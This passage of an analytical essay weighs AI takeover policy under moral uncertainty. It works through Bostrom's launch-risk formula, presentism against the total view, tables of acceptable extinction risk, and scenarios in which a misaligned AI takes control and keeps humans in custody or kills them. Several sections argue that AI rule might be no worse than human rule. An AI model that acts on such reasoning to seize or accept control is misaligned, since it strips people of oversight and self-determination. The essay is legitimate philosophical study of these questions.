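where x is the risk, m₀ and m₁ are yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. The high threshold depends on a very large gain in lifespan. If success raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, with no change in quality, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Bostrom then lets people wait while researchers make the system safer. Waiting a year reduces the risk of catastrophe, but about 2.5% of people die of other causes in the meantime. If safety work reduces the risk at a continuous rate r, his formula for the best launch date implies that people should wait until the risk has fallen to

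(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

For safety work that removes a tenth of the risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the figure is 18.6%. Starting from a 50% risk, that means waiting a little over nine years. A later version assumes that safety work goes fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can test the system itself. The best policy is then often what Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means building the system quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before deployment.

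Bostrom's simple model leaves out custody because it treats failure as immediate death for everyone. He returns to the possibility briefly at the end, saying that since some people might survive a misaligned superintelligence, the highest tolerable probability of building one is "plausibly as high as 100%". Survival alone would not justify that figure. If misaligned AI killed half of people, as Greenblatt expects, and the rest lived out their normal 40 years, launching would raise average life expectancy only when the chance of misalignment was below 98.6%. To reach 100%, at least some survivors must live much longer than they would have otherwise, so the AI that took power from them must also have treated their ageing.

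In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the paper's restriction to a person-affecting view a deniability clause, because it lets Bostrom argue for speed and then disown the advice when challenged. He adds that the model counts people's well-being but mostly ignores their other preferences, including the wish for humanity to continue. The model also leaves out consent. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches a superintelligence.

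Bostrom says that the analysis alone supports no particular policy. But in the paper's conclusion he also says that developing superintelligence is like surgery, not Russian roulette, without adding that this holds only if future generations don't count. Other critics have also complained that the paper presents a conditional result as all-things-considered advice. That is a fair criticism of the wording, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic. Bostrom has since said that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, and that it may be one part of a more plausible view, or a caucus in a moral parliament.

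Taken as one caucus among several, presentism's 97% is an input to the decision and not the answer. The worked case shows how far it can move. Suppose that humanity has a 10,000-generation future without superintelligence, and that a successful launch makes the present generation's lives worth 35 units instead of 1 while leaving later generations as they were. Averaging over the two theories then accepts these risks of extinction from an immediate launch:

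| Credence in the total view | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 0% | 97% |
| 1% | 25% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 0.7% |
| 100% | 0.3% |

These figures assume that a world without superintelligence is safe, which Bostrom denies. If humanity otherwise faced a 10% chance of early extinction from other causes, and a successful launch removed it, the total view would permit roughly ten percentage points more risk. Even so, a person who is 90% sure of presentism should not act on a threshold close to presentism's if they average across moral views.

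### How longer lives change the policy choice

Bostrom's lifespans also change the choice between prevention and survival. If 40 years of life for everyone now alive counts as one unit, flourishing with 1,400-year lives is worth 35 units on presentism instead of 1. The effect on the choice depends on whether people in custody also get the longer lives.

If they don't, custody is still worth 0.8. A takeover equally likely to end in custody or extinction is worth 0.4, so prevention gains 0.01 × (35 − 0.4), or 0.346, while survival gains only 0.08. Presentism now gives the same ranking as the total view: prevention first, the mixed option second and survival last. Any rule that respects a unanimous ranking therefore gives the same answer.

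If people in custody do get longer lives, custody is worth 80% of 35, or 28 units, and a takeover is worth 14 on average. Under presentism, prevention then gains 0.21 and survival gains 2.8, so the disagreement returns and is stronger.

| Option | Total view, custody without longer lives | Presentism, custody without longer lives | Total view, custody with longer lives | Presentism, custody with longer lives |
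|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 100.1 | 0.346 | 99.9 | 0.21 |
| Mixed | 84.1 | 0.341 | 86.2 | 2.41 |
| Survival | 5.1 | 0.08 | 7.8 | 2.80 |

With longer lives in custody, expected choiceworthiness ranks prevention above survival only if credence in the total view is over about 2.7%. The mixed option ranks above both when that credence is between 0.5% and 13.8%, a much wider range than in the original case. Someone with 5% or 10% credence would now divide their efforts between prevention and survival, even without bargaining or rescaling.

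The total-view columns leave the later generations' combined well-being unchanged. That fits a world with room for a fixed number of people, where longer lives mean fewer births. If just as many people were born and all of them lived 35 times as long, every gain on both theories would be 35 times as large. Prevention would then overtake survival at a credence of about 0.08%, as it did originally.

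Nobody in this debate has estimated how likely an AI is to extend the lives of the people it rules. Under presentism, even a low chance could rank survival above prevention. This happens once people now alive can expect an average of more than about 133 further years in custody, counting those who die in the takeover as zero. If the only possibilities are no extension and the full extension, a 9.3% chance of the full extension is enough. Christiano's argument that keeping humans alive would take few resources gives some reason to take such a chance seriously, because an AI able to cure ageing could presumably do that with few resources too. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that the AI would also have to want to extend lives, and to want this for people as they are.

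Prevention can also have a drawback that the three policies leave out. If avoiding a takeover meant never building superintelligence, people now alive would keep their ordinary lives, worth 1 unit. Custody with longer lives would be worth 28 times as much to them, and even a takeover with a 50% chance of killing everyone would be worth 14 times as much. Presentism would therefore rank a guaranteed takeover above a world without superintelligence. This result matches Bostrom's 100% figure, expressed in the terms of the worked case, and is a good reason to doubt that well-being is all that matters to people now alive.

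Delay raises a milder form of the same problem. Suppose the chance of a takeover is 50% and custody does not lengthen lives. If superintelligence is postponed by a year, people now alive lose about 0.41 units, because some of them die before it arrives. On presentism, the delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of a takeover by at least about 1.2 percentage points. On the total view, a cut of less than a hundredth of a point is enough. The two theories can therefore agree that preventing a takeover matters most and still disagree about whether to delay superintelligence.

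### AI minds on the total view

On the total view, the case for prevention depends on the assumption that AI minds do no better after a takeover. There is an argument that this assumption is unjustified and that the total view may not favour human control. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave no civilisation, but an AI takeover would leave the AIs. They could settle other planets, and if they were conscious, their well-being would count as much as anyone's.

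The argument is only that nobody has shown AI rule to be worse than human rule, not that it would be better. Consciousness seems to have evolved separately in humans and octopuses, whose last common ancestor was a very simple worm, so it may not be rare among complex minds. AIs that learn from human writing might pick up many human moral concepts. Humans are mostly not trying to maximise total well-being, so leaving them in charge does not guarantee that outcome.

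One reply is that well-being created on purpose could be far greater, for the same resources, than well-being that is a by-product of AIs' other work. The outcome then depends on whether whoever is in control wants to create good lives, and some humans certainly do. In a simple model, there are a million possible values, and humans hold a thousand of them, including yours. Under human control, yours gets a thousandth of the resources. If a takeover replaced the thousand human values with a thousand drawn at random, yours would get a millionth on average.

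The model's result depends on the assumption that the AIs' values are drawn at random. If half of them came from the human thousand, yours would have a 50% chance of being included, and its expected share would be 1/2,000. Human control would then be twice as good by your standards, rather than a thousand times. The reply therefore depends on how much a misaligned AI's values would overlap with human ones, which Christiano and Soares disagreed about.

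In the worked case, let A be the extra well-being of AI minds after a takeover, in the same units. The gain from prevention on the total view becomes

0.01 × (10,000 − 25.4 − A)

The gain from survival is still 5.08, because the AI minds exist in both custody and extinction. It exceeds the gain from prevention once A passes about 9,470, and prevention becomes harmful once A passes about 9,975, roughly the value of the whole human future. A could easily be larger than that, since AI minds could far outnumber people. If the AIs suffered, A could be negative, and prevention would be worth even more. The total view's support for human control therefore depends on A, which nobody knows how to estimate.

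A large A would also reverse the effect of overpowering. If A were 20,000, prevention would lose about 100 units on the total view and gain 0.006 on presentism. Under plain averaging, a credence of just 0.006% in the total view would then be enough to justify rejecting prevention, even if prevention cost nothing.

AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest essay published in September, warns of something similar. It argues that many people who shape AI at the leading companies are total utilitarians or close to it. If AIs could turn resources into happiness more efficiently than people can, total utilitarianism would favour giving the AIs everything. The essay criticises a proposal by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom to give such AIs 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%, comparing this arrangement to keeping humans in a terrarium. The human share is a hundred thousand times as large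 as a billionth, but the essay's point is about which side utilitarians would choose if they couldn't have both.

The essay's evidence about what people in the industry believe is thin. It relies partly on their social and professional ties to the effective altruism movement, which show little about their willingness to risk extinction. It also cites researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AIs to be morally superior. The essay concedes that possibly none of the people it names endorse extinction.

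There is also a reply to its inference from the theory to the danger. A total utilitarian who is unsure whether AIs are conscious has a reason to keep humans in control for now, because people could later decide to share the future with AI minds, whereas extinction is irreversible. This reply assumes that people would make that later decision well, and the argument for neutrality about AI rule gives some reason to doubt that they would.

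Few of the people the essay worries about are likely to be certain of total utilitarianism, so the danger also depends on how they handle their doubts. Someone with 10% credence in the total view and 90% in presentism who expected A to be 20,000 would oppose prevention if they averaged across the two theories, but support it under My Favourite Theory. In a parliament, the total view's ten delegates would have to persuade the presentists, who lose from a takeover unless custody brings longer lives. The essay recommends a different theory, Eigenism, which gives more weight to the well-being of those to whom one is more closely connected. Changing the decision rule could provide much of the same protection for people who can't rule out the total view.

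### Aggregation methods and takeover policy in 2026

A limited search found no 2026 work that applies a method for moral uncertainty to AI takeover policy. Bostrom's remark about a caucus suggests such an application, but his paper has no second caucus and no voting rule.

*Accounting for Context* (2026) comes closest in method, though it concerns the moral credences of an artificial agent, FROBO, rather than a regulator's. The paper argues that these credences should reflect the agent's circumstances as well as people's opinions. Applying utilitarianism means predicting the consequences of a huge number of possible actions, which an agent with limited computing power will do unreliably. FROBO should therefore give precedence to deontology even if most people prefer utilitarianism. Uncertainty about distant consequences could also lower the credence in utilitarianism.

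A regulator might borrow the idea and give the total view less weight because nobody can forecast 10,000 generations. But in the original case, a credence of 10% would have to shrink by a factor of about 26 before averaging stopped selecting prevention. The adjustment is also questionable in principle, because a theory can be true and still hard to apply. A regulator who doubts the forecasts can instead lower the probability that a policy will affect the distant future, without becoming more confident that future people don't count.
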